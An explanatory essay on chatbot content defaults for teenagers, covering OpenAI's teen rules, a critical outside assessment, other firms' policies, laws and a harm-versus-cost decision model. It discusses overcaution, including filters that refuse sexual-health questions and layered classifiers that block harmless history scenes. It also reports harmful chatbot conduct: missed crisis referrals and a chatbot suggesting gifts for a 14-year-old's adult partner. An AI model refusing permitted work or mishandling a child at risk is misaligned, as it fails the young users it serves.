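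The same rules apply to users aged 13 and 17. This does not fit well with the advice OpenAI published alongside its principles. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of the principles, encouraged developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users". One practical reason for having a single teen version may be that teenagers are difficult to sort by age.

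### Weapons and past attacks

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced limits on practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse. For teenagers, the limits apply "even when a question appears harmless", according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Teenagers can still ask for help preventing or calming a violent situation.

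ChatGPT will also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognize warning signs.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't define the warning signs. That matters for a teenager who spends a month writing a war novel with ChatGPT, because they may return to the same subject every evening, as a person with a violent obsession might.

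### The evidence OpenAI cites

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) also offers other companies six written policies, on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. A developer gives a policy as instructions to gpt-oss-safeguard, a free OpenAI model, which judges whether a piece of text breaks it. Developers can edit the policies or ignore them.

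In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced that the company would notify parents with linked accounts if it deactivated their teenager's account over violent threats or acts. The post also argued against keeping teenagers off chatbots, on the grounds that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That is a good reason to keep those uses available, but the same teenagers may also use it for other things.

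The company has given a basis for each set of rules:

| Rules | Basis given | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18 Principles, December 2025 | "Grounded in developmental science"; outside experts saw a preview | OpenAI |
| Policies for developers, March 2026 | "Careful review of existing research" on teenagers' development; advice from Common Sense Media and everyone.ai | OpenAI |
| Alerts about deactivated accounts, July 2026 | Advice from experts, including Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence | OpenAI |
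| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | The Under-18 Principles, "developmental science and guidance from experts" | OpenAI |
| Automatic ending of chats, October 2026 | Work with mental health and violence prevention experts | Bot Mutiny |

None of the four posts from December to August names a study of violent or sexual media. The August post links to research on learning to support the claim that students remember more when they retrieve and explain material themselves, but for the content protections it refers only to developmental science in general. So readers can't tell whether the ban on violent roleplay is based on the experiments with games, on the idea that taking part affects children more than watching, or on the judgment of the experts OpenAI consulted.

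The American Psychological Association's published comment doesn't fill this gap. Evans said that young people might benefit from AI if they balance it with human contact, and that trusted adults should supervise and discuss their use. The comment is about precaution and supervision and doesn't mention violence, so it isn't evidence that the Association endorses a ban on fictional sword fights.

To support the October measures, OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo followed the company's links to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, who denies guilt. The other was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so 200 referrals is about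 one for every five million users. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals involved minors, so the number provides almost no support for a rule aimed at teenagers.

The company has also started publishing under-18 evaluations for new models in areas such as violence and sexual content. Like the outside researchers' tests, these measure only how well a model follows the chosen standards.

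### A violent scene for a history assignment

Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for a realistic scene of hand-to-hand fighting in a First World War trench, for a history class. The answer depends first on the age on the account. The teen version applies if the student gave a true date of birth, but if the student claimed to be 21, the outcome depends on age prediction. Homework questions presumably count as a sign of youth, but history teachers also ask about trenches. A teacher the system mistakes for a teenager will get the toned-down scene until Persona confirms the teacher's age.

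OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a comparison of adult and teen accounts, describes the model's instructions for adults as a balance between safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy. Teenagers get additional protection from harmful topics. A third-person account of soldiers fighting with clubs and bayonets seems to be allowed if it isn't too graphic. That limit is hard to define for this subject, because a trench fight in which nobody is visibly hurt would give the student a false idea of the war.

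The format of a request can change the answer. If the student writes "you be the German soldier and I'll attack you", the request becomes first-person violent roleplay, and the school assignment probably won't exempt it. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the ban on romantic and sexual roleplay holds even for historical or educational prompts. The same presumably applies to violent roleplay. A soldier's diary, which teachers often set as an exercise, is a less clear case because it is in the first person but the student only reads it, without playing a part.

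The "Reduce sensitive content" setting then adds further caution about gore, unless a parent has turned it off. Classifiers may also check the text. OpenAI has not made its internal filters public, but the developer policies show how one can work. A second model checks whether the scene meets a written definition of graphic violence.

Adding layers catches more of the scenes that OpenAI wants to stop, but it also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the model and a classifier each stop 80 percent of scenes that are too gory and wrongly stop 5 percent of acceptable history scenes. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of the gory scenes get past both, but together they block nearly 10 percent of the acceptable ones. In practice the two layers probably misjudge many of the same scenes, so adding the second would stop fewer additional scenes of either kind than this example suggests.

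The student might next ask about the grenades that soldiers improvised from jam tins. ChatGPT can explain why the army needed them, but under the October limits it should not give a teenager the materials and steps for making them, even though the student has shown no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. If the assignment were about a school shooting instead of a battle, ChatGPT would refuse to reconstruct the attack for either the student or the teacher.

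### The October 2026 assessment

The Youth AI Safety Institute happened to test ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August 2026, just before ChatGPT for Teens launched. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in total. In October it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

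Some protections worked, such as ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Support for teenagers in a crisis was much worse. After the launch, the chatbot failed to refer users to help in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. On three of the five most severe harms, it fell below the institute's 95 percent threshold. Despite the new rules, it still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person. Mock and colleagues had found a similar contrast between sexual boundaries and indirect signs of suicide risk. Recognizing a request for a sex scene is probably easier than noticing that a tired, sarcastic 15-year-old is in danger.

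Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parental alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute took this as a sign that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have started and finished before parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This could explain the missing alerts and the difference between new and old accounts, since the controls would have had time to activate on the older ones. The institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in teen mode, but that doesn't establish that the alerts were working. OpenAI's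 reply doesn't explain the missed crisis referrals, though, because ChatGPT should direct a suicidal teenager to help whether or not a parent has linked an account.

The reply also doesn't explain why the accounts that testers registered as adult never switched to the teen version, which is the most important result for a content default. The testers used these accounts repeatedly over many days, and none switched even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI lists stated age among the signals its system uses, but stating an age in a chat was apparently not enough.

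Real teenagers may be easier to detect than the testers were. Adults posing as 13-year-olds may use an account during office hours and work through a list of prompts, while a real 13-year-old logs on after school and asks about fractions. The test therefore can't measure what share of teenagers with false birth dates the system misses, but it does show that a child can state their age and still get the adult default. That is a more basic failure than misjudging age from someone's habits.

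The institute reports that some protections were worse after the new mode launched than before, but OpenAI could have changed the underlying model during the same weeks. Repeating the same prompts can't separate the two causes. The summary of results also gives no figure for violent roleplay, so the overall rating is little evidence of how ChatGPT handles a fictional fight.

The institute's parent organization, Common Sense Media, receives funding from OpenAI and advised the company on the developer policies in March. The institute says that it alone controls its findings. Its report gave a funder the rating "Unacceptable Risk", which makes it hard to suspect that the funding led to leniency. But an advocacy group may also benefit from alarming results, so the individual findings deserve more attention than the rating.

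### Rules at other companies

Other companies have set different limits. The rules below are those they had announced by early 2026. Companies revise their rules often, so some may have changed since.

| Company | Minimum age | Violence | Sexual content | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 13, or younger on an account a parent manages | No gratuitous gore for any user | No explicit scenes for any user | A parent can turn Gemini off for a child under 13 |
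| Meta (Meta AI) | 13 | Modeled on PG-13 films | Modeled on PG-13 films | A parent must approve looser settings on Instagram |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 18 | No teen version | No teen version | Nobody |
| xAI (Grok) | 13, with a parent's permission | Filtered in an optional Kids Mode | Filtered in an optional Kids Mode | A parent can turn Kids Mode on |
| Character.AI | 18 for open-ended chat | No open-ended chat for minors | No open-ended chat for minors | Nobody |

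Meta's film standard and OpenAI's roleplay rule would lead to different results for the same scene. Many PG-13 films show many deaths but very little blood, so a chatbot that followed the film standard could play out a bloodless sword fight with a 14-year-old. OpenAI's rule forbids that fight but might allow a grimmer one in a short story. Meta went further in January 2026, when it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

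A minimum age of 18 spares a company from deciding what a teenager should see only if the company can keep teenagers out. A 15-year-old who gets into an adults-only service with a false birth date will usually get the adult default, because the company has no teen version. The company can close the account if it finds out, but the teenager may open another.

xAI's approach reverses the usual effect of a default. A filter that someone has to turn on protects mainly the children of parents who know about it, and those parents are probably the ones who already pay attention to what their children do online.

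### What the law requires

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them that the chatbot is an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The law sets no limit on fictional violence. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage violence, self-harm or disordered eating.

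The duties toward minors depend on what the operator knows, which gives a company a reason not to find out a user's age. Another California law from 2025, due to take effect in January 2027, reduces that incentive by requiring makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age bracket to apps. The brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. A developer could use them to set different defaults for younger and older teenagers without estimating anyone's age, although a false age entered at setup could put a user in the wrong bracket.

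Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age and distort the person's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that pressured a lonely 14-year-old into self-harm, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a single battle scene.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was designed mainly for search engines and services where users share content, but it also covers some chatbots, including those that search the web or produce pornographic images. Its definition of pornographic content excludes text-only material, so a written sex scene does not trigger the age checks that a pornographic video does. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This change would not affect most fictional violence, which is legal.

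Australia's rules come closest to setting a default for violence. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require chatbot services to protect children from sexually explicit material, content that encourages self-harm, and "high-impact" violence. Australia's film classification system restricts films to adults at the high-impact level. An ordinary trench fight would fall below that level, so the developer still has to decide what a 15-year-old's history assignment may contain.

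## Choosing a default when the harm is uncertain

Where the law leaves violent fiction to the developer, the developer has to weigh a harm that researchers dispute against losses that few people count. A reasonable rule is to restrict content when the expected harm prevented exceeds the expected cost. Applying it takes four estimates:

- *P*, the probability that the effect is real, meaning that the content makes some teenagers worse and doesn't just attract those who were already aggressive
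- *S*, the size of the effect if it is real, as the number of extra harmed teenagers per 1,000
- *F*, the fraction of that harm that the restriction prevents
- *N*, the number of teenagers per 1,000 who lose a legitimate use that they value

It also takes two judgments that no study can supply: how bad one case of harm is (*H*) and how bad one lost use is (*L*). The restriction is worthwhile if

*P* × *S* × *F* × *H* > *N* × *L*

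One case of harm must be more than *N* ÷ (*P* × *S* × *F*) times as bad as one lost use.

### A worked example

In this example, the two estimates of harm come from the earlier calculation of extra highly aggressive teenagers per 1,000 exposed, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose a developer turns off violent roleplay for 1,000 teenagers. The rule halves the effect of violent media on them, but 300 of them lose something they value, such as a pirate adventure. Assume for now that the effect is certainly real.

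| Estimate of the effect | Extra cases per 1,000 | Cases prevented | Restrict if one case is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (correlation of 0.08) | 9.2 | 4.6 | About 65 lost uses |
| Lower (correlation of 0.012) | 1.2 | 0.6 | About 500 lost uses |

The threshold differs by a factor of nearly eight between the two scientific estimates, but people still have to judge how many lost adventures are as bad as one more highly aggressive teenager. A parent whose child came home with a split lip might say 1,000 and would restrict under either estimate. Someone who thinks the extra aggression is mostly shouting, and that imaginative play matters a great deal at 13, might say 20 and restrict under neither. Learning which estimate was right would change the decision only for people whose answer lies between 65 and 500.

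A developer can weight the estimates by how likely each is to be right. Suppose it gives the higher one a 30 percent chance, the lower one 40 percent, and no effect 30 percent. The expected number of extra cases is then about 3.2 per 1,000, the rule prevents half of them, and the threshold is about 185. About 85 percent of the expected harm comes from the chance that the higher estimate is right, so even a developer who doubts that estimate can't ignore it.

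The assumption that the rule halves the effect is generous, because teenagers also see violence in games, films and other companies' chatbots. If roleplay with this chatbot made up a tenth of their violent media, and the rule removed half of that tenth, the thresholds would rise to about 650 and 5,000. The thresholds could also be too high, because the example counts aggression but not nightmares or distress.

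Errors in age checks add to the losses because they also restrict adults. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the middle threshold restricted 45 adults along with 90 minors. If those adults lose something as often as the teenagers do, there are 150 more losses for every 1,000 restricted minors, and the earlier figure of 65 rises to about 98. Letting parents change the setting reduces the losses. If parents restore roleplay for 100 of the 300 teenagers who miss it, the 65 falls to about 43, provided roleplay would not have harmed any of those 100.

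The example also treats all 300 losses as equal. If one of the 300 people wanted to know whether what an uncle did counts as abuse, losing that answer could outweigh the other 299 losses. A developer should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of request.

### Precaution

Child-safety groups tend to think a modest chance of serious harm justifies action. 5Rights' *Child Online Safety Toolkit*, a guide from a British children's charity, recommends the precautionary principle for technology that may affect children. It uses a UNESCO commission's definition, which calls for action when morally unacceptable harm is plausible but uncertain. Such harm includes threats to life or health and harm that is serious and effectively irreversible. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) was similarly cautious, concluding that nobody under 18 should use AI companions.

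*New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones* argues for precaution on the grounds that the standard of proof should depend on who is deciding. It appeared in After Babel, a newsletter connected with *The Anxious Generation*, a book that blames phones and social media for declining adolescent mental health. The article says that proof beyond reasonable doubt suits criminal trials, where a false conviction is much worse than a false acquittal, but that legislators should often act when the evidence makes harm more likely than not. It says parents can use an even lower standard, because they want to know whether a product is safe enough for their child.

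Like a parent, a developer can act without punishing anyone and can reverse its decision a month later. But unlike a parent, who decides for one child they know well, it decides for millions, including children whose parents would have chosen differently. That is a good reason to let parents change a precautionary default when the content is only entertainment.

Advocates of precaution also point to product safety. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* reports that after the testing company UL toughened its standards for hairdryers in the early 1990s, electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to one in seven years. But it is hard to identify even one case of harm that a violent story caused, whereas investigators could tell when a hairdryer had killed someone. Restricting violent stories also takes away what the teenager wanted, while a safer hairdryer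 still dried hair.

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) made a more damaging objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argued that the principle, in its strong form, forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, because each carries risks. A chatbot that talks to a child about abuse might say something harmful, and one that refuses might leave the child with the abuser. Both harms are plausible and serious, so the principle forbids both responses.

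Defenders can instead adopt a milder version that recommends reversible precautions with few drawbacks against grave harms. This is sensible, but deciding which precautions qualify means estimating their drawbacks, as the decision rule requires. The UNESCO definition also covers less than its users may expect. It supports refusing to explain how to build a bomb but gives little support for banning a sword fight between pirates, because the feared result is a small rise in shoving and yelling, which is hardly irreversible.

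### Children's rights

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to information and expression as well as to protection. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) explains how these rights apply online, and draws on a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. The Committee accepts precautionary measures and wants children protected from harmful content. But it says any restriction on their expression, including a filter, should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and children should be told the reason for it in language they understand. It also says content controls should stop harmful material without restricting access to other information.

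The Committee also relies on children's "evolving capacities", meaning that they gradually gain understanding and independence. This counts against a single setting for ages 13 to 17. However, 5Rights' *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) warns that a 15-year-old may face far greater risk than a 5-year-old in many situations, because older children use more services with less supervision.

On this view, adding up gains and losses can be unfair to a minority. Suppose a broad filter slightly reassures 900 families and keeps one gay teenager from learning how to avoid an infection. If each family's small benefit counts, enough of these benefits will outweigh the teenager's loss. Someone who takes the right to health information seriously would refuse that trade, however many families benefited. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* makes a related point when it calls safety "the minimum requirement, not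 the goal".

But the rights don't determine where to set a default for violent roleplay. Whether a restriction is "necessary and proportionate" depends on how harmful the content is, which researchers haven't settled. The Committee also lists violent and sexual content among the risks that states should protect children from, without saying how much violence is too much. The Convention binds governments, and the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, has never ratified it.

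Even so, a developer can use the rights to decide which losses to weigh most heavily. The rights also require whoever restricts content to give a reason, and they rule out restricting it secretly. But telling a 13-year-old that a scene is for adults only may make it more attractive, so a developer could explain the rules once, in plain words on the settings page, instead of putting a warning on every scene.

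### Evidential restraint

A third group thinks weak evidence should not justify restricting anyone. Ferguson (2018) points out that American politicians wanted to regulate violent games in the 1990s, when there was little research and most of it found no link to harm. Findings of harm became more common after the 1999 Columbine school shooting, which the public associated with the game *Doom*. On this account, the alarm preceded the evidence, which is a reason to distrust the next alarm.

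Finding a harm doesn't show that a given rule will reduce it. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) make this point in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, which compares how three American organizations reported on social media and adolescent health. The reports drew on similar types of research, but fewer than 1 percent of their sources overlapped. The National Academies found that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The US Surgeon General's Office found too little evidence to call social media sufficiently safe, and urged limits on children's access.

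Those two findings are compatible, because evidence can be too weak to show either harm or safety. The organizations disagreed partly about which side has to prove its case, and more studies of the same quality wouldn't resolve that.

People who accept that violent games do some harm may still oppose restrictions. VanderWeele helped estimate that most of the effects in the games research are harmful but small. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, to which he belongs, holds that such findings don't justify extreme censorship. It wants producers to learn about the evidence and consumers to ask whether they have better things to do with their time.

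Waiting for good evidence is a problem because companies control much of what researchers need to produce it. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and Cornell University's J. Nathan Matias describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and obstruct access to data, so independent scientists can't produce strong causal evidence in time. The lack of evidence then weakens the case for regulation, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. If AI developers may leave all content available to minors until someone proves harm, they benefit from making that harm hard to study.

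Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", an adjustable threshold for starting to test a safety measure. The threshold would drop for a company that blocks independent research and hides its own tests. This answers the strongest versions of the argument for restraint, but it helps supporters of strict rules only a little, because it lowers the bar only for testing a restriction. A company that bans violent roleplay and never measures the result has not met even this standard. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that policy has to proceed on incomplete information, so they and Orben may be closer than their reputations suggest. All three would object to a rule whose makers overstated the evidence for it.

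### Five requests at 13 and 17

In the table, "open" means a teenager can get the content without anyone's permission, "parent-adjustable" means a parent can loosen a milder default, and "locked" means neither the teenager nor a parent can change the restriction. The fifth request has two rows because filters often treat sexual health questions and explicit sexual content as the same thing.

| Request | Main grounds for restricting | Age 13 | Age 17 |
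|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in history or news | Values: sparing children distress | Open | Open |
| Graphic violent fiction | Values, and some risk of fright | Parent-adjustable | Open |
| Violent roleplay | Media effects, which are uncertain | Parent-adjustable | Open |
| Practical weapons information | Direct danger, sometimes law | Locked | Locked |
| Sexual health questions | Values, which don't outweigh the need | Open | Open |
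| Explicit sexual content | Law and values | Locked | Locked |

**Violence in history or news.** A 13-year-old might ask a chatbot what poison gas did to soldiers, or what happened in a shooting on that morning's news. The aggression research is mostly about entertainment, so it provides little reason to refuse. Nearly every student has to learn about a war, so a restriction would affect many students. The chatbot can still adjust its answer to the child's age. It might explain that the gas burned men's lungs and that many died slowly, and go into more detail if the student asks. A request to reconstruct how an attacker got past the doors should be treated like a request for weapons information.

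The main worries about showing graphic violent fiction to a 13-year-old are that it will disturb their sleep and that their family may consider it unsuitable. Parents usually know more about both than a developer does, so a sensible default would leave detailed gore out of a 13-year-old's horror story and let a parent allow it. The default for 17-year-olds should allow it. American shops already sell them M-rated games, and a written story is unlikely to be more disturbing than those.

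**Violent roleplay.** This is the only request where better media-effects research could easily change the answer. For a 13-year-old, the default could allow a bloodless sword fight but not torture or gore, and a parent could loosen or tighten it. That is more permissive than OpenAI's rule against all first-person violent roleplay with teenagers. To justify the stricter rule, a developer would have to believe that playing a fighter does much more harm than reading about one, or that a small rise in aggression is far worse than losing a lot of harmless play. Either position is defensible, but the developer should say which one it holds.

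The case for treating 13- and 17-year-olds differently also rests on weak evidence. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (2006) describes a theory that predicts larger long-term effects in children than in adults, which would favor more caution at 13. But Drummond and colleagues found that age made no difference in the longitudinal studies. The stronger argument for opening the setting at 17 is that a 17-year-old will soon make such choices without a parent.

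If the victim in a roleplay has a real classmate's name, the chatbot should stop the roleplay and ask what is going on, whatever the user's age or settings. The scene may be harmless venting, but it may also be a plan, in which case the reason to stop is direct danger to the classmate.

**Practical weapons information.** Instructions for making a bomb or getting around a metal detector could directly help someone already set on an attack. Very few teenagers are in that position, so the calculation differs considerably from the one for roleplay. Suppose, again as an illustration, that for every million teenagers a rule prevents one serious injury and frustrates 20,000 who were only curious. The rule is worthwhile if the injury is worse than 20,000 small disappointments, and most people would probably agree that it is, as long as the losses really are small.

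They are small only if the rule is narrow. A teenager who finds a gun in a cousin's bedroom needs to know to leave it alone and tell an adult, and a 17-year-old who hunts needs to know how to store a rifle. The rule should allow answers to both questions. The hunter can learn to shoot from a parent or in a safety course, where someone can see who is asking, so a parent has little need for a setting that allows what the rule restricts.

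A determined teenager can also find much of this with a search engine, so the rule prevents a smaller fraction of the harm. One of the practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed found it hard to judge a chatbot's answer for this reason. But a chatbot can still make dangerous information easier to get. In one test message from the same interviews, a young person mentioned failing an exam and asked where to find high bridges. In another, the request for overdose amounts sounded like an attempt to help someone else. A chatbot that supplied the addresses or the doses would save a suicidal teenager the effort of searching, at a moment when the delay might matter.

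An AI should answer sexual health questions at both ages, without alerting parents. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that children should have confidential access to trustworthy health information, and that online counseling services should not have to get a parent's consent. It also warns that monitoring software can stop a child from reaching a helpline. Parents should not be able to block the AI's answers, because a parent who is abusing the child could then block them too. The drawback is that some parents would rather answer such questions themselves, and they may be good at it.

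Poorly drawn categories can block these questions by accident. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) lists the categories used in several safety tests. MinorBench, the early test of refusals, puts sexually explicit material and "detailed discussions of sexual acts" in a single category. Explaining accurately how HIV spreads requires some discussion of sexual acts, so a model trained to avoid the whole category may refuse.

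A filter for sexual words can also miss a teenager who needs help. Cha and colleagues showed practitioners a message from a 14-year-old who wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. The message had no explicit content, and one chatbot suggested gifts. Another raised the age difference, which the practitioners preferred. One practitioner added that a child in this position would not call a sexual assault hotline, because the child doesn't see the relationship as violent. The chatbot would do better to say plainly that the relationship isn't okay and suggest an adult the child could talk to.

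**Explicit sexual content.** The research on pornography and early sex is too inconsistent to justify a lock by itself. The law on sexual material and minors gives stronger support, although it differs between countries and often treats text and images differently. The rest of the case depends on values. A chatbot that plays a lover to a 13-year-old behaves as a groomer does, and very few families would object to blocking it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children, recommends that intimate roleplay be off by default for minors.

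The case is weaker at 17. In many places a 17-year-old can legally have sex but can't buy pornography, and novels for teenagers include love scenes. A developer could allow a restrained love scene in a short story and still lock explicit scenes and all sexual roleplay. The developer should admit that the lock at 17 is based on law and a widely shared judgment, since nobody has shown that explicit scenes harm 17-year-olds.

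Parents could once buy a child a magazine that a shop could not sell to the child directly, but the case for giving them a switch here is weaker. A parent who hands over a magazine makes one decision about something they have seen. The switch would allow an unlimited series of sexual conversations that the parent never sees, and the parent most eager to turn it on may have bad reasons.

The settings differ between 13 and 17 only for fiction and roleplay. That is partly deliberate, because age checks often confuse younger and older teenagers. If the system gets the age wrong, a 13-year-old may read a gory story or a 17-year-old may get a tame one. Neither error is very serious, but an error about weapons or health information could be, so those settings are the same at both ages.

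Many parents never look at parent-adjustable settings, and 5Rights complains that companies outsource safety to parents. The default therefore has to be acceptable for a child whose parents never change it.

### Testing a default

A developer can check whether it chose a good default by running an A/B test, which companies already use to compare two versions of a product by giving each to a randomly chosen group of users. In a test with 13- to 15-year-olds, one group's chatbot might role-play a bloodless sword fight, while the other group's might offer to write the fight as a story.

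The company should preregister the test. The plan should name the main outcome, such as parents' ratings of physical aggression six months later, and state which participants the analysts may exclude, since the result of the *Minecraft* experiment depended on whether four children were excluded. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski suggest that people who review evidence state what would change their conclusions and work with colleagues who hold opposing views. If Bushman and Ferguson both signed the plan, neither could easily dismiss the result.

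Such a trial could detect only some of the effects in dispute. If the higher estimate is right and the strict default halves the effect, average aggression would fall by about 0.08 standard deviations. A trial would need about 2,450 teenagers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. If the lower estimate is right, the trial would need about 109,000 in each group, and far more if the chatbot supplies only a small part of the violence they see. A large company has enough users, but it would struggle to get that many parents to fill in questionnaires.

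The drawbacks of a restriction are much easier to measure. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen refusals, they could estimate the share that blocked harmless content, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The company could also ask teenagers what they did after a refusal, including whether they went to another chatbot. These figures would improve the estimates of *N* and *F* within weeks, while improving those of *P* and *S* might take years.

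When researchers can't assign users at random, they can sometimes use an age cutoff instead. If a company loosens a setting at 16, researchers can compare users just under 16 with users just over it, as they did for Australia's social media rule. This works badly at 18, because many teenagers also leave school or move out at about that age.

Outside researchers need access to the data, because a company that evaluates its own rule has an interest in the result. With the families' agreement, they could analyze conversations on the company's secure computers, with names removed, and publish without the company's approval. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue in *From social media to artificial intelligence* that the best way to get accurate evidence about AI and young people is to identify the recurring faults of earlier research and correct them in advance. Company records would address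 one of those faults, which is relying on what teenagers remember about their own use.

Orben and Matias also recommend public registries of incidents. These can give early warning of a new kind of harm but, like lawsuits, they can't show how common it is.

Every default should also have a review date, perhaps a year after launch, with a note of which results would justify loosening or tightening it. Without a review date, a temporary precaution can easily become permanent because nobody has a reason to reconsider it. Chatbots change so quickly that a study may describe a model the company has already replaced, so researchers should record which version each teenager used and repeat the cheaper measurements after major updates.

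Researchers can ethically assign minors at random only to defaults that informed people consider acceptable for them. Both the teenager and a parent must agree, and the study needs a rule for stopping early if one group does worse. An ordinary A/B test would not meet these conditions, because users often don't know they are taking part. Every group should keep access to crisis support and health information, and none should get weapons instructions or sexual roleplay.

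Requiring parents' consent protects children but skews a study's sample. Cha and colleagues note that the young people at highest risk are the least likely to take part in studies that require it, and that children may hide sensitive facts when they can't count on confidentiality. A trial might find a default harmless because the teenagers it would harm never enrolled. For the most dangerous situations, 5Rights recommends simulated child accounts, which let testers see how a chatbot responds without exposing a child to it. Social workers and therapists can then judge whether the response would help someone like the young people they see.
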